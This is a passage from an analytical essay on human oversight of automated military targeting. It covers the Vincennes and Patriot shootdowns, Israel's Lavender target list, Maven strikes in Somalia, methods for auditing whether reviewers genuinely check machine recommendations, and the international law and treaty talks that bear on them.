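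Nobody knows for certain why crew members saw a descent. Navy medical experts suggested that, under stress, the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The investigators also thought he might have confused the figures for range and height. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, gives another explanation. The airliner's track number had changed, and the system had reassigned the old number to a distant American jet, which was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. The official timeline may support this explanation, because it records an operator calling up the old number for five seconds and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots.

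The display made such mistakes easier. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, argued in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's ships did not have one, so operators had to mentally compare altitude readings from two different times during a battle. The large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude.

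The crew of the *Vincennes* overruled Aegis without realising it, because the people making the decision did not look at what it had measured. Nobody weighed the machine's reading against a colleague's word and chose the colleague, so it would be misleading to blame simple distrust of computers.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, made the opposite mistake that morning. He saw the aircraft climbing, noticed no fighter radar signals from it, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced *Vincennes* had a better picture. The *Vincennes* did have a better picture, but its captain was not using it.

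The cost rule does not excuse the mistake, but it helps explain why the false reports were so dangerous. A captain who wrongly holds fire may lose his ship. If he considers that as bad as shooting down an airliner, under the rule he may fire as soon as an attack is more likely than not. He needs much less evidence to reach a 50% threshold than a 95% one, so a single false report of descent could decide whether he fires.

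### Good grounds for overruling

The reasons a reviewer needs depend on whether the tool's record meets the threshold for action. If a tool is right 90% of the time in similar cases and a strike requires 95%, the reviewer can refuse without giving a reason, but approving the strike requires further reason beyond the tool's judgment. Organisations often mistakenly ask reviewers to justify the refusal instead.

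If the tool's record is above the threshold, the reviewer needs evidence strong enough to bring the chance that it is right below the threshold. Suppose the tool is right in 99% of such cases, or odds of 99 to 1, and a strike requires 95%, or 19 to 1. The evidence must then be at least 5.2 times (99 ÷ 19) as likely at a wrong target as at a genuine one. A row of ambulances that the tool did not count would be strong enough, whether it is 50 times as likely at a wrong target or only 10, but an out-of-state address in a bail case would not.

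Like the broken leg, evidence of this kind is a fact with a plain meaning that the tool lacked or had wrong. The reviewer can name it, as in "the wall in this week's picture is not in the file", and someone else can check it. The military code on the *Vincennes* was also specific, but it did not hold up when a crew member checked it. The report that the aircraft was descending was worse evidence, because it was a person's reading of a number that the machine had measured directly. People are very unlikely to measure height better than a radar, though they can often judge better than a machine what a building is for.

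The reviewer in the example objected to 6 of 10 bad targets and 14 of 90 good ones, so an objection was about four times as likely when the target was bad. Such an objection would deserve a good deal of weight against a tool that is right 96% of the time, but not quite enough to justify overruling one that is right 99% of the time. Most reviewers have no such record, so we don't know how much weight their unease deserves. The bail study suggests that acting on many of their objections would not help or would make decisions worse.

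Even so, reviewers should not suppress their unease. The nurse who gave the insulin went back to the patient's earlier records because of unease. An uneasy reviewer should hold the strike for as long as the target's urgency allows, say what would settle the doubt, and have someone check.

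## Checking in seconds: Patriot missiles and the Lavender system

Looking into a doubt before a strike takes time, and some reviewers have almost none. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews had a minute or less to decide whether to fire at what their screens showed as an incoming missile. In Gaza in late 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The missile crews had to hurry because a real missile would soon have hit something, while the Israeli officers were under pressure from their army to get through a long list quickly.

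### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence system

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery's radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the object, and a small crew watches from a van. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so a confused operator who does nothing allows the launch.

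In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years at the Army Research Laboratory, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing by mistake mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly, and the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984.

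That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles because nobody can work through each step of such an engagement by hand in time. The Army was very pleased with the result, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble, to no effect. Over the following years the Army gave operators less training and put less experienced crews at the consoles.

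### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the object an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, and the crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

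The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but either would leave a crew little time to investigate.

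The crew had one check, the query, but Patriot's computer also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile. An operator who took the silence as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

The Tornado was silent because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The British board found several other causes, and all of them arose before the crew saw the symbol:

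- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The board thought it should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded those codes into this battery.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
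- The planners who set the height and speed for returning aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

The board also believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it is hard to wait when a missile seems to be seconds away.

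### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

Patriot's rate of destroying friendly aircraft was very low per flight but high per decision to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. US batteries fired at those nine missiles and at two friendly aircraft, 11 engagements in all. That is one fatal mistake in about 20,500 flights, but two in 11 engagements, or 18%.

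A crew needs to know the 18%, because it has a decision to make only when the screen shows a threat. The base-rate problem is the same as in the city with few military buildings, but more extreme, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The anti-radiation label was even less reliable. None of the 11 engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile, so the label was wrong the one time a US crew fired because of it. No operator could work this out in a minute, but before the war a planner could have estimated how many such missiles to expect and how many friendly jets would be returning.

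(Some accounts count three incidents, because an American F-16 pilot, alarmed when a Patriot radar locked on to his aircraft, fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.)

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, some units put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything was fired. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the death of a Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

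White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises Central Command's inquiry, a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which marked it as one. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others.

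Hawley's account differs in saying that the only missile track was a false one created by electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the batteries' agreement was poor evidence of a missile, because their own radars had produced the track. Crews had some reason to be suspicious. A television reporter with a Patriot unit, quoted in the AI Incident Database, described operators who kept seeing incoming missiles that sometimes did not exist.

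The tactical director at the headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting them prepared in case they were needed. But only standby was stopping the automatic mode from firing, and the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

Commanders had meant to add a human decision before each launch. In practice, they had added an order that made the computer fire when the person giving it meant only to prepare. The Post's account simply says that the headquarters ordered two missiles launched, perhaps because the investigators judged the order by its effect.

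An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train. They blamed what they called undisciplined automation, in which nobody had tested whether operators could do the work that the designers left them. Bainbridge had criticised a similar practice in chemical plants. The team also blamed over-reliance by the crews, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed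 Forces Journal, 2011) as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

The team did not put most of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. Patriot units had a culture of trusting the system without question, and the Army's own board criticised their training for drilling routines at the expense of judgment. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but this finding did not reach the crews' training or procedures, so they had little reason to doubt the screen.

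The British board and the Defense Science Board both agreed with Hawley that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. Hawley might be inclined to see the shootdowns as confirming the trouble he had predicted 11 years earlier, but they do match his warning closely.

### What the Army changed, and what it didn't

The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the battery cannot fire until an operator consents. This prevents an order to get ready from causing a launch, as the standby trick was supposed to do. Weapon Safe would probably have saved White. It might well not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the screen and chose to fire, and being asked for consent would have given them no new information about the target.

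Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security, and that the person's intervention can even be harmful. For example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch, because the computer handles the launch better and a correction could cause a crash.

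Instructors now also use incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to query the computer's classification instead of accepting it. The Army tested a larger control centre, having accepted that two people in a van were too few to run an air battle. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, stopped them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles arrive too fast for anyone to ask. No more missiles came, and the restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

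The Army never fixed its crews' lack of expertise, which Hawley thought was the most important problem. It did not lengthen training by much, and it kept moving soldiers to other posts before they became good at the job, which his research suggests takes several years. His team showed that crews could learn through deliberate practice on hard cases, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its training around the method. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

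The Pentagon had also never clearly defined the "positive human control" that its rules require. Hawley writes that in practice, people claimed to have met the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

There are good reasons to let Patriot fire automatically. It probably stopped all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, and some commanders feared that such missiles might carry chemical warheads. If dozens arrived at once, operators who had to approve each launch could be overwhelmed, and Hawley accepts that automatic firing is the right choice in that case. He criticizes the Army for using a mode suited to a mass missile attack when almost everything in the sky was friendly.

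### A list of 37,000 people

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article published in April in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system that scored people rather than flying objects. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants, as Fortune (2024) summarised it, and those with high scores became potential targets. At its longest, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people.

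Intelligence staff had checked a sample and found Lavender about 90% accurate at identifying militants. In the first weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had chosen someone. One officer said people served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military later called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark". It said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and that such tools had made its work more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The army's statement that people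 decide and the officers' statements about how long they took may both be true, because an officer can sign off on a recommendation in 20 seconds.

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on more than a dozen people. It reports that before the war, the army wanted two pieces of intelligence from human sources to back up a prediction by Lavender, and that it cut this to one at the outset of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no corroboration, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. One source thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work".

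Dwoskin also reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings, took between three minutes and five hours, at least nine times as long as the 20-second check. The figures may describe different kinds of target or different weeks, and since the sources are anonymous, nobody outside the army can say how common the 20-second check was.

### What 90% accuracy meant

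If 90% of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, the other 3,700 were not. The army had wrongly listed these people but had not necessarily killed them, because the list was of potential targets.

The 3,700 is also imprecise. With a hypothetical sample of 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The checkers also had to decide who counted as a militant. According to Fortune, the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the checkers also counted such workers as militants, they would have marked some of Lavender's errors as correct.

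The officers reportedly spent so little time on each name partly because most people on the list were of low importance. But under the cost rule, a less important target calls for stronger evidence. If a 90% chance of a correct identification is just enough to justify attacking a senior militant, and missing a junior one does a quarter as much harm, the required chance for the junior one is about 97%, so Lavender's score alone would not be enough.

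### What a 20-second check could find

Checking that a target is male would catch only mistakes where Lavender had marked a woman. Suppose that all real militants are men and that 5% of the wrongly listed people are women. The check removes 185 names and leaves 3,515 mistakes among 36,815 people, so the list goes from 90% accurate to about 90.5%. Even if half of the wrongly listed people were women, which is unlikely for a system trained on known militants, the list would be only about 95% accurate.

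Other mistakes need evidence that a reviewer cannot find in 20 seconds.

| Mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The target is a woman | A glance at a photograph |
| The target has the same name as a militant | A photograph or identity number that matches the original intelligence |
| A civil defence worker has a militant's pattern of contacts | Somebody who knows what he does |
| A former member has left the group | Recent intelligence from a human source |
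| The right man is at home with his family | Somebody watching the house shortly before the strike |

One of Dwoskin's sources said that soldiers used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that those people were still active members, which facial recognition could not show.

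Dwoskin reports that analysts could open the information behind a Lavender prediction, so the system's judgments were at least partly explained. Factors that raised a person's score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. An analyst with an hour to check could ask whether a man had changed phones because he was hiding or because he had lost his home. The reports that senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, so they could not ask this.

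Even perfect identification would not have protected the people around a target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, says the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas member. At that limit, 100 strikes could kill 1,500 civilians, in addition to the 10 men Lavender had misidentified.

A reviewer had little chance of checking the estimates of civilian harm either. One unit used software that counted the mobile phones in a district, divided the count by the number of residents, and showed a green light for buildings where occupancy was 25% or less. If 1,000 people normally live in a district and the software counts 200 phones, it reports 20% and shows green. But if only half of the people there have a working phone, 400 are present, so occupancy is 40% and the light should not be green. A soldier told Dwoskin that the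 method ignored dead batteries and children without phones. A commander would have had to know this already to doubt the green light.

### Was there really no time?

Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 1,850 hours at three minutes each and 37,000 hours at an hour each. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any moment and worked only on this list, they could have spent an hour on every name in a little over two weeks.

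They had other work, and even an hour may not be enough for a check. If there is no human source, more time at a desk won't produce one. Still, the calculation suggests that the 20-second check resulted from a decision about pace, as did the tight timetable before the strike on Minab.

These systems were built largely for speed. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the army's signals intelligence unit, had written of the "human bottleneck" that AI could remove. Checking was part of that bottleneck. Before the change, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it.

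Supporters answer that finding targets faster shortens wars and so saves lives. That could be true if the targets were equally good. But two of Dwoskin's sources said an audit of one language tool found it less accurate than a human officer, and the army has not published a comparison of Lavender with human officers.

### Checks that must come first

A reviewer with seconds to spare can only use answers that somebody has already prepared. For a missile battery, this means that the following work has to be done before the crew starts its shift:

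- Planners estimate how many real threats of each kind to expect, and narrow the computer's criteria to match.
- Technicians load every identification code, and controllers test each aircraft's reply after take-off, as the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended after the Tornado inquiry.
- Instructors show crews what the system's known false alarms look like.
- Commanders make sure that an order means the same thing to the person giving it and to the machine.

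With these in place, a minute is enough for a useful question, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on that path.

For a list of people, staff need to settle who counts as a militant, examine a sample closely to learn what kinds of mistake the tool makes, and find independent evidence about each person before the name goes to an officer for approval. The 20-second checks would take 206 hours in total, which staff could instead use to examine 206 names for an hour each. That wouldn't find most of the 3,700 mistakes, but it might show, for example, that many of the people wrongly listed were civil defence workers, whom the army could then remove from the whole list at once. Commanders also need to limit how many names they send to each reviewer, because a rule that requires a human source has little effect when the reviewer has no time to look for one.

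Nobody can know in advance who will be in a house on a given night, so somebody has to check shortly before the strike, and the plan has to leave time for that.

Commanders also have to decide beforehand what happens if time runs out before the check is finished. When many ballistic missiles are falling on a city, it may be right for the battery to fire unless someone objects. A man at home with his family will usually still be there to investigate tomorrow, so an unfinished check should stop the strike.

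## Testing whether the checking is real

Commanders can order all of these checks and still not know whether anyone carries them out. An officer's signature looks the same whether the officer spent an hour or 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, so a commander, auditor or court needs other evidence to tell the difference.

### What the rate of overruling hides

Organisations often point to how many recommendations their reviewers overrule. In this invented example, two units each review 1,000 recommendations.

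| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the tool | 10 | 100 |
| Recommendations the reviewers overrule, all of them wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 90 |

Two units could each overrule 1% of recommendations even if Unit A has an excellent tool and reviewers who catch every mistake, while Unit B has a poor tool and reviewers who miss nine mistakes in ten. A low rate therefore doesn't show how well reviewers are checking. Neither does a high rate, since the bail judges overruled their tool often and mostly made the results worse.

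Correct paperwork is weak evidence too. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the staff had followed standard procedures. If both findings are right, the procedures were not good enough to prevent the mistake, and an auditor who asked only whether staff had followed them would have found nothing wrong. (Whether AI played any part in the strike is unclear.)

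### Planting errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the tester knows are wrong and count how many they catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag through, the computer tells them the threat was fake and logs the result. Supervisors can then estimate how often each screener would catch a real bomb, even though almost no passenger carries one.

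Planted threats may also make screeners more alert. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in simplified pictures of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of errors during a week-long test with planted errors than after it ends. Planting a few errors all the time avoids this problem.

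An army could test its target reviewers in the same way:

1. Testers pick sites that they have confirmed are civilian, and prepare files that look like the tool's real ones. Each file contains a kind of mistake that has happened before, such as a ten-year-old label.
2. They add these files to the ordinary queue, rarely enough that reviewers don't expect one.
3. They also track sound recommendations whose truth they know, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error.
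4. They record each decision and which documents the reviewer opened, and then tell the reviewer the answer.

The software must also prevent a planted target from ever reaching anyone who can fire at it. A screener who falls for a fake bomb harms nobody, but a false target that escapes from a test could get people killed. Some armies may therefore prefer to run the test on a separate copy of the system, although reviewers who know they are in an exercise will probably take more care. For Patriot crews, the only sensible place to run the test is a simulator.

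#### Reading the result

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. Because luck affects how many they catch, their true rate probably lies between 63% and 84%. If another unit's reviewers catch 41 of 60, the difference is therefore weak evidence that they are worse at checking. Four times as many planted errors would narrow the range by about half. Catching 180 of 240, for example, would put the true rate between 69% and 80%.

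The catch rate is useful only alongside the tool's own error rate. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers also refuse 5% of the 900 sound ones. They approve 855 sound recommendations and 25 wrong ones, so about 97% of the approved strikes have the right target. At the ends of the range, the figure would be 96% or 98%, which is still enough for the commander who requires 95%. But if 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewers approve 760 sound ones and 50 wrong ones. Only 94% of the approved strikes then have the right target, so the commander should not rely on the tool and these reviewers together.

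Testers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed, as software engineers have done to estimate the bugs left in a program. Suppose the same reviewers caught 30 real errors while the test was running. If they catch 75% of errors, there were about 40 and they missed 10. If they catch between 63% and 84%, they missed between 6 and 18. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They are probably harder, because a tester can plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

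An overall rate can also conceal a serious weakness. The 45 catches might break down like this:

| Kind of planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph in the file contradicts the description | 30 | 29 |
| Everything in the file matches, but the file is out of date | 30 | 16 |

These reviewers read files carefully but often fail to look beyond them. Judging by the published accounts, the error at Minab was mostly of the kind in the lower row. If testers had planted only contradictions, the reviewers would have scored 97%, and the army would have had no warning that its reviewers might approve a similar strike.

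Planted recommendations do not test for omission errors, because reviewers never see the cases that the tool passes over. Testers can instead feed the tool known military buildings and see whether it flags them, or have someone examine a random sample of unflagged cases from scratch. Random sampling takes a lot of work. In the city example, 20 of the 9,624 unflagged buildings were military, so a sample of 500 would contain only about one.

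### Time and files opened

Most software can record when a reviewer opened a case, which documents they looked at and when they decided. A very short review is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't really check, since nobody can check in 20 seconds whether a man has left an armed group. A long review is weaker evidence that they did, because they may have spent the time on something else, as the Colorado teams did when they explained away scores.

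Auditors should ask for the spread of review times, not just the average. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 targets in 20 seconds each and spends an hour on each of 10 others. The average is over six minutes, although 90% of the targets got only 20 seconds. Comparing busy nights with quiet ones also helps. If the time per case falls whenever the queue grows, reviewers are adjusting how much they check to the length of the queue.

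A court without access to secret logs can calculate the most time reviewers could have spent on each target. If six officers worked a 12-hour shift and approved 800 targets, they had at most 5.4 minutes per target, even if they took no breaks and had no other duties. The court can compare that with how long a careful person takes to do the checks the army says its officers did.

If commanders start rewarding long reviews, officers will leave files open while they do something else. A log of which sources they consulted is harder to fake than review time. For an old target such as Minab, the log could show whether anybody had opened a picture more recent than the label.

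### What would have changed the reviewer's mind

Auditors can also ask reviewers what would have made them refuse, and where they looked for it. An officer at Minab might have answered "a separate entrance from the street, or any sign of children". Auditors could then check whether the officer had looked for either. An officer who can think of nothing, or who mentions only the tool's high confidence, was not really checking.

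When reviewers approve a strike, they should write down what fact would have changed their decision. If they wait until a strike has gone wrong, they will have time and a motive to think of good reasons. Written answers can still turn into stock phrases that people paste into every file, so auditors need to test some of them. They can take an approved file, add the fact that the reviewer said would matter, and give the file to the reviewer's colleagues among their ordinary work. If the colleagues approve it anyway, the unit is not applying its own standard.

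Another version of the test measures how much the machine's recommendations affect reviewers' decisions. Two groups of reviewers receive the same 100 files, but only one group sees the recommendations. If that group approves 85 and the other approves 55, the recommendations have changed the outcome in at least 30 cases. The change may be an improvement if the tool is better than the reviewers, so the testers need to know the correct decision for each file. Either way, the army could no longer claim that the software only advises and has little effect on the decision.

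### Counting the dead

All these tests measure the review, not the strikes that follow. Somebody has to investigate afterwards to find out whether the approved targets were the right ones, and the answer depends heavily on who investigates.

Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from air strikes, has counted between 91 and 167 civilians killed by American forces in 37 incidents in Somalia. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the American forces had confirmed five deaths. The official figure used to be lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs these operations, acknowledged only two civilian casualties, the woman and child killed in 2018, from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. An auditor who relied on the official record would have concluded that the review process was almost perfect.

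The public now has less of an official record to check, because Africa Command stopped publishing estimates of casualties and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Official reviews can still reach uncomfortable findings. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that accepted this toll for two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike.

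#### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a study in which Shabibi tried to find out what happened to civilians when the US military started using AI. Shabibi compared the two years before the military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

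| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

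Even if the increase was real, the study can't show that Maven caused it. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017. Until then, commanders had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules were already in force for about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

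The main obstacle is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concedes that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The figures do count against the claim that AI has made strikes safer for civilians, because its supporters have no evidence of this from Somalia. Palantir's spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. If the military recorded how it used the software in each strike and gave those records to an independent investigator, the investigator could compare similar strikes with and without it.

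Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. This detection would count as a success in a test of how well Maven finds vehicles, but the software had not established who was inside, which the commander needed to know.

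### What the law requires

The most important rule is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Under another article, attackers who doubt whether a school or house is in military use must presume that it is not.

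The duty applies to every attack, including one that software recommended. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Israel has not joined. However, the ICRC considers the duty to verify to be part of customary law, which binds all states, and the United States accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum time and no required percentage. An army could argue that a proper check was not feasible at the pace of the campaign. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is seconds away has a good case. The argument is weaker for a fixed building or a list of names, because the duty also covers the people who planned the campaign, and they could have chosen a slower pace. The tests in this section give a court evidence of whether a check was feasible,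 for example by showing that it took ten minutes in the units that did one.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly mentions automation bias. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI so that those people understand its limits and are less likely to follow it uncritically. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

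#### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks have the opposite limitation, because they may eventually lead to a binding treaty but do not cover software that only recommends targets. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts, as of December 2025 defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft would not apply to Maven, because a person approves each strike.

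The draft said states "should" prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but did not make this a duty. That guidance might help the people who decide where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, but it would do nothing for an officer with a queue of Maven's recommendations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a campaign group's statement to the experts in March, called for a binding treaty that would make such requirements obligations.

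The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced late changes and that the experts had deleted important paragraphs. Turkey agreed to the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the final session.

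The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over the next two years, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution. But the members decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A binding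 treaty is therefore unlikely before 2028, and on the current definition it would still leave out systems like Maven.

#### Directive 3000.09 and the EU's AI Act

The Pentagon's rules have the same gap. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets. They attribute this to a mistaken assumption that such systems leave human judgment intact because a person still authorises the strike.

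Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon extend the directive to require one named person accountable for each engagement, careful operator review of every AI-generated target at each stage, logs that auditors can read, and legal reviews of the software. The logs are the most useful proposal for an auditor, because without them a named person and a required review could add only another signature. They also want to preserve the written reasoning of AI models, which is worth having as a record, although it may leave out what produced the model's answer.

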